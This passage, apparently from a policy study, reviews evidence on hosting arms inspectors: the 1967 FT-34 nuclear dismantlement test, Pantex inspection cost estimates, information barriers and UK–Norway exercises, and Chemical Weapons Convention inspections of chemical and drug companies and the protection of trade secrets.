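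The inspecting side would lose more, because a satellite cannot measure a crate or confirm that the host has not removed a warhead from a missile before showing it. Remote inspection therefore suits limits on missiles and launchers better than limits on warheads, and it would do little to find weapons in a building that the host never opens.

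## Tests and cost studies of inspection at nuclear weapon plants

START let inspectors count the warheads on a missile but did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. To confirm that a host has destroyed a warhead, inspectors would have to visit the plant where workers take it apart. The tools, shipping containers and even dust there can reveal how a weapon works. No treaty between the United States and Russia has given inspectors this access, so evidence about such inspections comes from tests, cost studies and exercises.

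### The 1967 field test

In 1965 the United States proposed at the United Nations that it and the Soviet Union destroy a substantial number of nuclear weapons and transfer the uranium and plutonium to peaceful uses. Officials in Washington then wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn by watching the destruction, and they assigned a test to Project Cloud Gap. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up the project in 1963 to test whether arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The once-secret final report on the test, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), calls it Field Test 34, or FT-34.

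The test ran from June to October 1967 at four plants owned by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then made American nuclear weapons. Workers at Pantex, in Texas, took the weapons apart and burned the explosives. Rocky Flats, in Colorado, recovered the plutonium, and the Y-12 plant, in Tennessee, recovered the uranium. Paducah, in Kentucky, melted down or buried most of the remaining parts. All four plants continued normal production, so staff put up partitions, curtains and plastic sheeting to hide it.

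Twenty-six current or former military officers played the inspectors, in teams of two or four. All had some experience with nuclear weapons, chemistry or both. The organisers mixed 40 real weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes and asked the teams to identify which were real. The fakes ranged from a nearly empty practice bomb to a modified training warhead for the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, which the organisers expected to fool everyone. Specialists from the commission attended every inspection and recorded each classified fact in view. The organisers made no attempt to hide the weapons' secrets because they wanted to learn which secrets would need protection.

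The teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one before. Other specialists assessed a fifth level, complete access, only on paper.

| Access to the weapons | Classified items exposed | Weapons identified correctly | Value of the information to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only, with size and weight | 34 | 48% | 8.6 |
| Plus open access doors and Geiger counters | 41 | 68% | 18.1 |
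| Plus photographs, neutron counters and gamma-ray detectors | 60 | 75% | 27.4 |
| Plus X-ray images | 112 | 80% | 97.2 |
| Complete access to the dismantling (on paper) | not counted | 100% | 445.2 |

The item counts cover the whole process, from plant tours to laboratory tests, and include a secret twice if inspectors could learn it in two places. Without repeats, the lowest level exposed 33 secrets and the highest exposed 60. The values in the last column are average scores, on a relative scale, from anonymous nuclear weapons experts.

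Inspectors who saw only the outside of the weapons learned almost nothing about whether they were real. The teams spotted 3 per cent of the fakes and wrongly rejected 15 per cent of the real weapons. They would have been right more often, 56 per cent of the time, if they had called every weapon real without looking, because 40 of the 72 were real.

Yet even this level of access exposed 34 classified items, 21 through tours of the plants and only two through inspection of the weapons. Inspectors worked out the size of some weapons' nuclear cores from empty shipping containers, which the commission did not classify. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and laboratory analysis revealed another secret. The final report warned that inspectors could carry such dust out on their shoes without the escorts noticing.

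X-rays were a poor trade-off for the host because they exposed 52 more classified items but raised the share of correct answers by only five percentage points. *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff memo written a month after the test, made the same criticism. The staff doubted that anything short of exploding a weapon could prove it was real, but they did not recommend doing so.

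### What makes the test unusual

Most evidence about hosting inspectors consists of forecasts, bills or the absence of a known spy case. FT-34 measured both what the host would lose and what the inspectors would gain, at the same plants and with the same weapons, as the organisers varied the access. A government could use the results to estimate how much information it would reveal in exchange for extra confidence. Letting inspectors open access doors and use Geiger counters revealed about half a point of information value for each percentage point of accuracy gained. Adding X-rays revealed about 14 points for each further percentage point, nearly thirty times as much.

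These ratios are rough, though the direction of the result is more reliable. The organisers designed three of the four types of fake so that inspectors would detect them at successively higher levels of access, which partly determined how fast accuracy would rise. The experts also disagreed about what the secrets were worth, and a few very high scores pulled up the average for complete access.

Team size mattered much less than access. Teams of four correctly identified 73 per cent of the weapons and teams of two 63 per cent, a difference the report did not consider important. A host negotiating an inspection would therefore do better to focus on inspectors' access than on their number.

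On average, the inspectors recorded only 56 per cent of the classified items exposed, mainly because they lacked the skill to recognise the rest. Soviet weapon designers would probably have recognised more.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that a specially built plant could protect most of the secrets. The plant would use tools that did not fit any particular weapon, mask the weapons' revealing features, and blend the uranium before inspectors tested it. At the lowest level of access, it would expose one classified item instead of 34, but inspectors would have little idea whether the weapons were real. With X-rays, the plant would still expose 59 items.

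The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff also wanted a separate plant, but they doubted the value of the field test itself. The American proposal was meant to take uranium and plutonium out of military use, so if the Soviet Union handed over the agreed amount, it hardly mattered whether the material came from real weapons. This is a good objection for a treaty about nuclear material, because inspectors can weigh and test the material without learning how a bomb works. It does not apply to a treaty that limits the number of warheads, because a host could hand over spare material and keep its weapons.

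### What Pantex expected to pay

In March 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki that the next arms treaty, START III, should include measures to monitor the destruction of warheads. The U.S. Department of Energy, which by then owned the weapon plants, had already begun to study what hosting Russian inspectors would involve. Pantex was now the only American plant that took warheads apart, and it also maintained the ones the country was keeping, so inspectors who came to see retired weapons would be working close to current ones.

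The department's planners assumed that as many as ten inspectors would visit up to 12 times a year, for up to five working days each time. Four of the visits could come at 48 hours' notice, and the team could split into three groups. The planners compared four options.

| Option | First visit, $ million | Each year, $ million | Confidence that dismantling took place | Risk of losing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
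| Monitored storage | 2.5 | 1.5 | low | low |
| Portal monitoring | 12 | 7 | moderate | low to moderate |
| Following warheads to and from the workshop | 6.5 | 2.5 | moderate | moderate |
| Watching the dismantling, directly or by camera | 6.5 | 2.5 | moderate | high |

Under the first option, inspectors would check warheads and parts in the storage area and follow them to the gate of the dismantling area. The other three options would add to these checks. Portal monitoring would keep inspectors at Pantex permanently, at a cost of $5.5 million a year, to check everything that entered or left a closed-off part of the dismantling area. The ratings in the table assume that the two countries would not share weapon design secrets. Sharing them would raise the inspectors' confidence and, in most cases, the risk to the host.

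The three more intrusive options all gave moderate confidence in Russian compliance, but portal monitoring carried the least risk to American secrets because the inspectors would stay outside while the work went on. It would cost $5.5 million more to set up than watching the dismantling, and $4.5 million more a year. The planners doubted that Russia would agree to it, since permanent inspectors had been hard to negotiate before.

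Each routine visit after the first would cost only $120,000 to $200,000. The first would cost more because Pantex would have to rearrange the plant. Staff would empty at least two storage buildings for treaty warheads and might put up an opaque wall or fence to hide the rest. In the dismantling area, they would set aside a group of workshops and block the connecting corridors with temporary walls or guards. Portal monitoring would also require a new entrance with a covered loading dock, offices for the inspectors and a break room ventilated well enough for smoking.

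Almost every employee at Pantex knew something secret about nuclear weapons, so the planners thought the plant would probably need separate break rooms to stop its staff and the inspectors from fraternising. In Utah, by contrast, American escorts had driven Soviet inspectors to ball games and service clubs.

The cost figures leave out lost production, which the planners rated separately as an effect on the plant's operations. They rated it low for monitored storage, moderate for portal monitoring and for following warheads, and high for watching the dismantling. Those ratings assumed the department would change its safety and security rules so that other work could continue during a visit. Without such changes, Pantex would have to stop some or all of its production while inspectors were there. Twelve five-day visits total 60 working days, or about a quarter of a working year, so lost production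 could easily have been the largest cost.

The estimates also exclude inspection equipment and about $200,000 a year for OSIA's escorts, interpreters and travel. The planners called their figures preliminary and meant them mainly for comparing the options. They did not estimate the cost of a leak. The U.S. Department of Energy said only that the financial loss would be significant if inspectors discovered a weakness in warheads the country still relied on.

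The study rated the risk to secrets as low, moderate or high and recommended measuring it. FT-34 had measured it at Pantex thirty years earlier, but the planners' survey of previous work covered only studies published since 1990.

### How an information barrier works

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999) describes two constraints on any method of monitoring dismantlement. Inspectors need enough evidence that the host has taken a warhead apart, but they must not learn how to design one. An information barrier is equipment that is meant to satisfy both constraints. It measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

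British and Norwegian laboratories built a simple information barrier under the UK–Norway Initiative, a research programme that began in 2007. It consisted of a radiation detector and an electronic unit with a red and a green light, according to the UK–Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010). It tested for cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium in a mock weapon.

1. The two sides agree on a question in advance, such as whether a sealed container holds at least a certain amount of cobalt-60.
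2. The host's staff set up the detector beside the container while the inspectors watch.
3. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. Each radioactive substance gives off its own pattern, and cobalt-60 has two strong lines, at 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts.
4. Software in the electronic unit checks whether the pattern matches and is strong enough.
5. The green light comes on if the answer is yes. The red light means that the substance is missing or that there is too little of it.
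6. The unit deletes the measurements.

The inspectors never see the recorded energies, which could reveal what a real warhead contains and how its contents are arranged. The two sides have to fix the threshold beforehand, because inspectors who could change it between measurements could work out the secret amount. If each answer halved the possible range, ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

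A simple test for nuclear material cannot tell a warhead from a box containing plutonium. The hollow practice bomb in FT-34 contained a small ball of plutonium, so it would have passed a test for plutonium alone. A more demanding device could compare each warhead with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and show only whether the two matched. In November 1996 American officials demonstrated measurements of this kind to Russian visitors at Oak Ridge, using uranium parts from real weapons.

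A template works only if the warhead it was made from is genuine. The U.S. Department of Energy suggested checking the template while the warhead was still in military custody, for instance when it was mounted on a missile, where a host is less likely to have put a fake. The department ruled out X-rays for this because it considered them too revealing, even if the two countries had agreed to exchange secret design information.

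### Leaking and lying

The host and the inspectors each have reason to distrust an information barrier supplied by the other. A device from the inspectors could contain a hidden memory chip or transmitter that carries away the full measurement, while the host could rig its own device to show a green light whatever the container held.

FT-34 showed that a host could usually falsify measurements made on its own equipment without being caught. In one part of the test, inspectors analysed uranium and plutonium in the plants' laboratories while staff secretly adjusted instruments or swapped materials. Staff cheated in 187 of the 504 operations, and the inspectors caught them seven times. They did so mostly because equipment broke or staff were careless. One technician, for example, mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part the night before. A team of three professional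 scientists caught nothing. Specialists concluded afterwards that a host could make uranium appear to contain about 5 per cent more of the isotope used in weapons than it did. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency therefore recommended that inspectors use laboratories they controlled, but this would leave the host unable to control what else they tested for.

Inspectors could catch a crude fraud by testing a device on an object with known, unclassified contents before using it on a secret one. But some instruments in FT-34 had parts that staff could switch on remotely after the inspectors had loaded their samples. A device with such a switch would pass the open test and then give a false result on the secret object.

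The British and Norwegian engineers designed their device together and built it from ordinary commercial components so that both sides could understand it. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the old one away to examine. This check is stronger if the inspectors choose modules at random. Suppose the host supplies ten seemingly identical modules, one of them rigged, and the inspectors pick one to use and five others to take apart. They have a one in ten chance of using the rigged module and a one in two chance of taking it apart, so if they can recognise a rigged module, the host is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed.

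After a measurement, the host could let inspectors examine every module except the one that processes the data, because that module has handled secret information. It is also the module a dishonest host would most want to rig, so inspectors have to resolve their doubts about it before the measurement, by examining others like it.

Two nuclear powers might find it easier to agree on equipment, since each already knows how to build a warhead, but they still have secrets to keep from each other. The United States and Britain have worked together on monitoring methods since 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016) describes a 2010–2011 exercise in which they played two fictional nuclear states, Tachonia and Avalonia.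 They negotiated which measuring equipment to use and how, and finished with a visit to verify the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead. According to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, participants from a wider group of countries, some without nuclear weapons, concluded that information barriers and careful procedures should make monitored dismantlement possible, though tough challenges remained.

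### A friendly host and a difficult one

Britain and Norway also tested managed access, in which the two sides negotiate limits on what inspectors may see and do, and the host must show compliance in some other way. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it get them, so a real leak could have breached the treaty. The two countries swapped roles for the first exercises. Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear state that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons.

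The inspectors first visited a mock weapon plant in Norway in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow one bomb through its dismantling. Before entering the secure area, they handed over phones and watches, changed into clothes the host provided and passed a metal detector search. Escorts kept them out of marked zones. They wrote in numbered notepads, which the host collected and read before releasing the notes.

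The host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements. To make the host's seals hard to copy, the inspectors added glue containing glitter and photographed the random pattern. They also swept the rooms for hidden radioactive material, which took a long time. Two prototypes of the information barrier worked.

The inspectors did not check whether the host had tampered with the equipment, so the exercise was a better test of whether the procedures protected secrets than of whether they would detect deception by the host. Because no real weapon secrets were at stake, the teams could find out whether the procedures were workable, but not how much a trained weapon designer would have learned. FT-34 was stronger on that question.

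The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) describes another exercise the two countries held in December 2010, with a less helpful host. This time Britain played Torland, in a low-security building at one of its Atomic Weapons Establishment sites. The organisers told the British team to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering solutions.

The host refused to release maps of the site, allow satellite positioning or explain how the weapon container was built. Only four inspectors could enter the storage building at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The host gave safety as the reason, but it also wanted small, short visits because they were easier to control. In a real inspection, the inspectors would have trouble telling these motives apart. The two sides also had not agreed on what counted as the building. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied only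 to the room with the container, but the host included the area where inspectors changed into protective clothing. Changing used up much of the visit.

The most instructive failure was in the handling of the seals. The inspectors chose two sets at random from the host's supply and took one away for destructive testing. The host carried the other in a clear plastic bag so that the inspectors could keep watching it. But on the way through the security checks both sides lost sight of the bag at times, even though the host had added escorts. A dishonest host could have swapped the seals in those moments, and the tests on the first set would then have shown nothing about the seals on the container.

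The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that a cooperative, proactive host could make inspection easier and increase confidence in the result. The strict host protected its information but made it harder for the inspectors to judge where someone could cheat. An honest host that refuses every request may therefore keep its secrets but fail to convince anyone that it has destroyed the bomb.

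## Inspections of chemical companies and the protection of trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, sends foreign inspectors into private factories that make ordinary goods such as pesticides and plastics. The treaty could hardly exempt these factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. A chemist can turn thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, into mustard gas in one step, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study of the treaty's effects on American industry.

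The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with little or no commercial use, Schedule 2 covers close precursors to weapons, which industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Companies that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals must report to the OPCW and accept routine inspections, which last up to four days at a Schedule 2 plant and one day at a Schedule 3 plant. Any member state can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or undeclared.

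### What the companies feared

A chemical firm's most valuable secrets may be details such as the temperature of a reaction or the order in which workers add the ingredients. The Office of Technology Assessment found that companies left much of this know-how unpatented, partly because a patent publishes the details and some countries did not enforce patents. An inspector who read one of these details off a gauge could therefore do the company lasting damage.

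Small, specialised firms had more to lose from inspections than large ones. Ralph Johnson, a vice president of Dixie Chemical in Texas, explained why at an April 1997 hearing, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Companies that make bulk chemicals such as ethylene can buy or license the process, and compete on the size and location of their plants. Dixie, with about 200 employees, made small batches using methods it had developed itself. Johnson said an inspector watching one reactor would learn its pressure, temperature, catalyst and ingredients, and the company could never make them secret again.

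The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, supported the treaty, but it had once expected such losses too. Will Carpenter, who led its work on the negotiations, said in 1989 that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". By 1997 the association believed that the final text had solved the problem. It also had a commercial interest in the treaty, because countries that joined would restrict trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with those that stayed out. The association estimated that staying out would put $500 million to $600 million a year in American imports and exports at risk.

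OTA thought inspections would add only marginally to the spying that chemical firms already faced. In a 1992 survey of American companies, eight of the eleven chemical firms that replied had suffered attempts to steal their secrets, and six incidents alone had cost $86 million. The sample was tiny, and victims were probably more likely to reply. Current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the incidents, and a rival could bribe an employee more easily than get a spy onto the right inspection team. Recruitment was a problem for the OPCW, however, because the people best qualified to inspect a chemical plant had often worked for a competitor.

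Companies also worried about their reputations and the expense. One industry official imagined a minor technical error leading to a headline that the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection.

American negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention often stressed the concerns of industry, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem. In June 1991 the American chemical trade association and its foreign counterparts proposed making every plant in the world that could produce weapons agents or their ingredients subject to random inspection. The US government at first favoured the idea, then narrowed it to keep routine inspectors away from sensitive military facilities.

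### What a host may cover, switch off or restrict

Managed access, the negotiated limits that Britain and Norway later tried out in their warhead exercises, is the treaty's main protection for hosts during a challenge inspection. The treaty's rules, online as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, allow a host to take measures such as these:

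- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover equipment, displays and stores;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- let inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, instead of opening them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

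Inspectors who choose laboratories at random are likely to find a large violation but will often miss a small one. Suppose a site has fifty similar laboratories and the inspectors may choose ten. If one laboratory is making a nerve agent, they have a 20 per cent chance of choosing it. If five are, the chance of choosing at least one rises to about 69 per cent. In either case the host keeps forty laboratories closed, but it has to prepare all fifty because it does not know which ten the inspectors will choose.

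A host that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. As under the INF Treaty, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from a doorway. In OTA's example, a company with a secret catalyst could give inspectors samples of the raw material and the finished product, but not of the mixture in between. The inspectors could then check both without learning how the company made the product.

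This duty is weaker than the one in START, under which a host usually had to satisfy the inspectors. A chemical plant contains far more legitimate secrets than a missile garage, and inspectors cannot rule out a violation in a room just by measuring it. The treaty instead discourages refusals by requiring inspectors to assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, so that other governments can draw their own conclusions.

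### A challenge inspection on paper

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a May 2002 meeting in Washington at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary challenge inspection. In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional republic of making nerve agents at a 700-acre industrial complex. Its evidence is a doctor's second-hand report, an intercepted telephone call about missing raw materials, and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

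The American request reaches the OPCW at 7.45 on a Monday morning. The organisation's 41-country Executive Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or beyond the scope of the treaty, but it does not do so. The OPCW wants to send thirty inspectors, but the two airlines that fly to the republic have only ten free seats each on their daily flights.

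The treaty then sets the timetable for a site that the host has not declared.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The host takes the team to the perimeter |
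| Within 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The team leaves unless the host agrees to an extension |

The perimeter is the line around the area that the requesting state wants inspected. It must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose all of the original area, so the host cannot leave a building out. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspection team reaches the site, the host's line becomes final.

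While the inspectors and the host negotiate, the inspectors can work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They can film the exits, take air and soil samples and point instruments inwards. They can also check departing vehicles under managed access, but they may not search people or private cars. A host could therefore remove small items, such as a notebook or flask, in an employee's car, but probably not large equipment such as a reactor.

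An undeclared site has up to five days, including the minimum notice, before inspectors enter. A company can use that time to find and cover its trade secrets, or to remove evidence of violations. At a plant that has declared its chemicals, the same steps take at most 39 hours.

An American company would have much less time to decide whether to cooperate. Under rules in force in April 2026, it must answer a request for consent within four hours. If it does not consent, the government will seek a criminal warrant, according to *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

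Senators and witnesses argued about this warrant in 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing and opposed the treaty, said that a state did not have to explain why it wanted an inspection, although the treaty requires a request to describe the suspected violation and include the information behind the suspicion. But the treaty sets no standard of proof, and an American judge would need probable cause to issue a criminal warrant. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official who worked at the nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, warned that a foreign government's evidence might not meet that standard, and that other countries would copy the American excuse for refusing. Senator Joe Biden replied that asking for a good reason was consistent with a treaty that did not allow frivolous inspections. The warrant protects American companies well, but it also gives other states a precedent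 for refusing access.

Tucker reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, and none had by the early 2020s. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. Tucker thought that governments had to weigh the politics of a request, the need to protect their intelligence sources and the possibility that the other side would retaliate with its own challenge.

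### What trial inspections found

By 1993, governments had held more than 200 trial inspections at their own countries' factories and government sites. The United States had held seven, two of which were only simulations.

In September 1990 Monsanto let a team conduct a trial challenge inspection with managed access at its herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and had been told to gather as many secrets as possible. By looking around and reading plant records, the engineer learned enough about the process to save a competitor significant development time and money, according to OTA.

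Monsanto's exercise is the best direct evidence that the companies' fears were reasonable, but its conditions favored the spy. The engineer spent two and a half days on spying, had no inspection work to do and was watched less closely than the rest of the team. The result therefore shows what a skilled visitor could learn from an ordinary plant under loose supervision. The exercise would have been more useful if Monsanto had repeated it with a full-time escort beside the engineer.

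At another American trial inspection, at a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore, the company installed a locked container on site for drawings and other sensitive papers, so that inspectors could consult them on later visits without taking them away.

Britain held trial challenge inspections at government sites, mainly to work out how to protect national security and intelligence secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the 2002 workshop that no building was so sensitive that the host could not give some form of access, but he stressed that the preparation had to be careful. "Some form of access" could mean very little, perhaps a glance through a door after days of preparation. Even so, American officials in 1987 had thought some of their sites too secret even to put on a list.

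The British trials also showed that too much help from hosts could make inspectors suspicious, because they felt they were being led around. Walker advised hosts to be open wherever they had nothing to protect, because this made inspectors more likely to believe them elsewhere. Employees who did not know an answer were to find it out instead of guessing, since inspectors might take a wrong guess for a lie.

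Most of these exercises used teams of about ten. A real challenge inspection of a large complex might need three times as many people, and the host would need many more escorts.

### What soil samples revealed at a rocket propellant plant

Managed access lets a host control which rooms inspectors enter and which papers and screens they see. It offers less protection against chemical sampling, because traces of production escape from the building.

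Bailey told the senators about experiments that tested this, quoting a paper by Ray McGuire, a chemist at Livermore. In one of the first experiments, a team collected soil and water from a few feet to a few metres outside buildings where workers made rocket propellant, and took no samples indoors. Chemists at Livermore then analysed the samples with several methods.

They could easily tell that the plant made rocket propellant, and in most cases whether it was for long-range or shorter-range missiles. They also identified some key ingredients of secret formulas, including chemicals that control how fast the fuel burns, but could not reproduce an exact recipe. From three more collections, one of wipes from machinery and walls and two of soil and waste water from outside, they identified the materials in use and some details of how workers processed them. Parts of these findings were classified.

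Bailey presented the propellant results as proof that inspectors could steal secrets with their inspection equipment. McGuire's paper was more cautious, noting that many of the methods would not be relevant to treaty inspections. The chemists had needed to combine several methods to get the secret information.

Tests at two commercial chemical plants are better evidence about the treaty, because they used the inspectors' main instrument, a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer. The machine separates a mixture by sending it through a long, thin tube, which some substances pass through faster than others. It then breaks each substance into charged fragments and measures their masses, which form a pattern that software can compare with a library of known chemicals. At one plant, the machine detected a chemical at least three weeks after production of the batch had ended. At the other, soil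 and water from outside the buildings contained the product, some of its starting materials and some of the intermediate chemicals formed while making it.

A chemist who knows the intermediate steps can work out much of a company's method. The persistence of chemical traces also helps honest inspectors, because a cheating host would struggle to remove them all in the five days before the inspectors entered.

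The treaty limits this risk by letting the host restrict the analysis to scheduled chemicals. The inspectors' software can then search only for those, much as an information barrier reports only whether a warhead passes. Distance may also help, since the samples at the propellant plant came from within a few metres of the buildings, while the strip where inspectors may sample before entering starts at least ten metres away. No published result shows how much less samples taken at that distance would reveal, and a drain could still carry waste past the fence.

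Bailey argued that a dishonest inspector could get around the restriction. Livermore had found that some of a sample stayed in the machine even after thorough cleaning, so a company would have to keep every part that had touched the sample, at a cost of about $15,000 per inspection. An inspector could also wipe a surface with a handkerchief or collect air in a fake ballpoint pen. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for the treaty, answered that the On-Site Inspection Agency had developed procedures for escorts to control the machine, and that managed access would keep inspectors away from secrets. Bailey pointed out that the samples in the propellant test had come from outdoors.

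Bailey's argument was technically stronger, since an escort guarding a door cannot guard the soil around the building. But it also implies that the risk is not unique to inspectors. A cleaner, a delivery driver or a building contractor could use a handkerchief the same way, without an escort and without having to persuade the OPCW to send a team.

Because of this risk, the Senate approved the treaty only on the condition that no sample leave the United States for analysis. The condition made it harder for a foreign laboratory to study a sample at length, but it also meant that inspectors with doubts had to rely on laboratories in the country they were inspecting. Inspectors who did this in the 1967 nuclear field test were easy to fool.

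### The first seven American companies

The OPCW began inspecting American companies in May 2000. That September the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, reported on the first seven. Brock presented the results to a House subcommittee in *Arms Control* (2000).

The companies believed they had protected their secrets while satisfying the inspectors, mostly by simple means. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals to a storeroom that the inspectors would not enter. Others covered pipe labels or procedure manuals, or made sure the screens in a control room showed nothing sensitive. Some summarized their production figures because the raw data would have revealed too much.

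Government staff helped companies prepare for the visits, as DTIRP did for defence contractors. During the inspections, officials from the Commerce and Defense Departments escorted the inspectors at all times, and an FBI official was on site for counterintelligence. The United States also used its right to reject inspectors to keep out Cubans and Iranians.

None of the companies reported bad publicity. One kept its inspection quiet because its neighbours had already objected to having the plant near their houses, while another told the local community in advance because it thought secrecy would do more harm if people found out.

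The companies' costs ranged from $6,000 to $107,000, and the table sets them beside earlier estimates.

| Estimate or report | Cost per inspection |
|---|---|
| First American trial inspection, 1989 | $10,000 |
| Dixie Chemical's forecast, 1997 | up to $50,000 |
| Sterling Chemicals' forecast, 1997 | at least $200,000–300,000 |
| Pentagon's estimate for large, complex or secret sites, 1993 | up to $200,000–500,000 |
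| First seven companies, 2000 | $6,000–107,000 |

Sterling's lowest figure was almost twice the highest that any of the seven reported. Sterling had told the Senate that it could not manage the extra work with its existing staff, although one of its senior executives had just signed the trade association's letter supporting the treaty. Dixie's estimate was within the range that companies later reported.

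Much of the spread in reported costs arose because the Commerce Department had asked companies for a total without saying what to include. One company counted the cost of its first report to the OPCW and of briefing its executives afterwards, and another included a practice inspection. Others counted only costs incurred between the official notice and the inspectors' departure. Some of the spread reflected differences in actual costs. One company stopped production for safety reasons and counted the lost business, and two hired outside lawyers. GAO did not audit any of the figures.

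The seven companies were not typical of the industry, because the OPCW had started with plants that handled Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. Those plants receive the longest and strictest inspections, so most others would probably pay less.

Brock's review may be too optimistic about trade secrets. It reported what company officials believed, at most four months after the inspections. According to OTA, a firm often discovers that it has lost a trade secret only when a foreign competitor starts selling a similar product at a lower price, which would normally take much longer than four months. The review is good evidence that the companies could carry out the precautions, but it could not have detected a successful theft.

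Inspectors have since made several thousand visits to chemical plants around the world, and there is no publicly known case of an inspector passing on a company's secrets. This experience is reassuring but thinly documented. Cost data have improved little, because the BIS rules of 2026 still require companies to report only their total costs and just encourage them to list categories such as staff time and lost production.

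The OPCW itself has been less secure. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into its wireless network and expelled them. In 2020 the organisation concluded that two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules over an investigation in Syria. As far as is publicly known, neither case concerned a company. But firms send their production figures to The Hague every year, and a thief who broke in there could take information about many plants without visiting any.

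### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The congressmen who heard GAO's findings were mainly interested in another treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. Since 1995 its members had been negotiating a protocol that would require states to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits. Many of the American sites would belong to drug companies.

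Drug companies shared the chemical industry's worries about secrets, publicity and cost, and their worry about secrets was stronger. Developing a new drug in the 1980s took an average of twelve years and about $194 million, according to OTA. Brock noted that a sample of a drug company's product might be enough to give a competitor an advantage. Living samples are riskier still, because a stolen microbe that produces a drug can multiply by itself, while a chemist who steals a solvent must still work out how to make more.

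Companies also had reason to worry about publicity. Bailey told the Senate about an exchange in which American and Russian officials visited each other's drug factories. After the Americans raised suspicions about a Russian site, the Russians toured an American company's plant and told reporters outside, in Russian, that it was involved in making biological weapons. The American press did not pick up the story. Biden replied that this was a good argument for international teams, since inspectors from several countries would be unlikely to support a false charge made in revenge.

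In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the talks in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft protocol. He said it would not help to catch cheaters and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The negotiations collapsed soon afterwards.

Supporters of the protocol, including European governments and many American arms control experts, replied that the draft already met the companies' concerns. It borrowed managed access from the chemical treaty and let the host decide how much to show on routine visits. Supporters also accused Washington of inconsistency for complaining that the visits were too weak after working to weaken them. Both American complaints could still be true. Because much of the equipment that makes a vaccine can also grow germs for a weapon, a visitor might learn a company's methods without learning whether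 it had broken the treaty.

Drug companies already admitted some foreign inspectors when they had something to gain. British regulators periodically inspected a few American plants that made sterile drugs for sale in Britain, and the companies paid for the visits. An arms inspector could offer a company only a finding that it had done nothing wrong, whereas a regulator could offer access to a market and needed the company's permission to release what it learned.

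The drug industry's influence on the decision is hard to judge. Mahley named business secrets as a reason, and the companies had lobbied for years against intrusive visits. But the government also had its own secrets to protect, as it had in the chemical talks. In September 2001 the American press revealed secret biodefence projects, including a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built in Nevada to see how easily terrorists could build one. Inspectors would have raised much harder questions at such a site than at a vaccine plant. Industry's objections were probably sincere, but they were also easier for the government to discuss in public than its own secrets.

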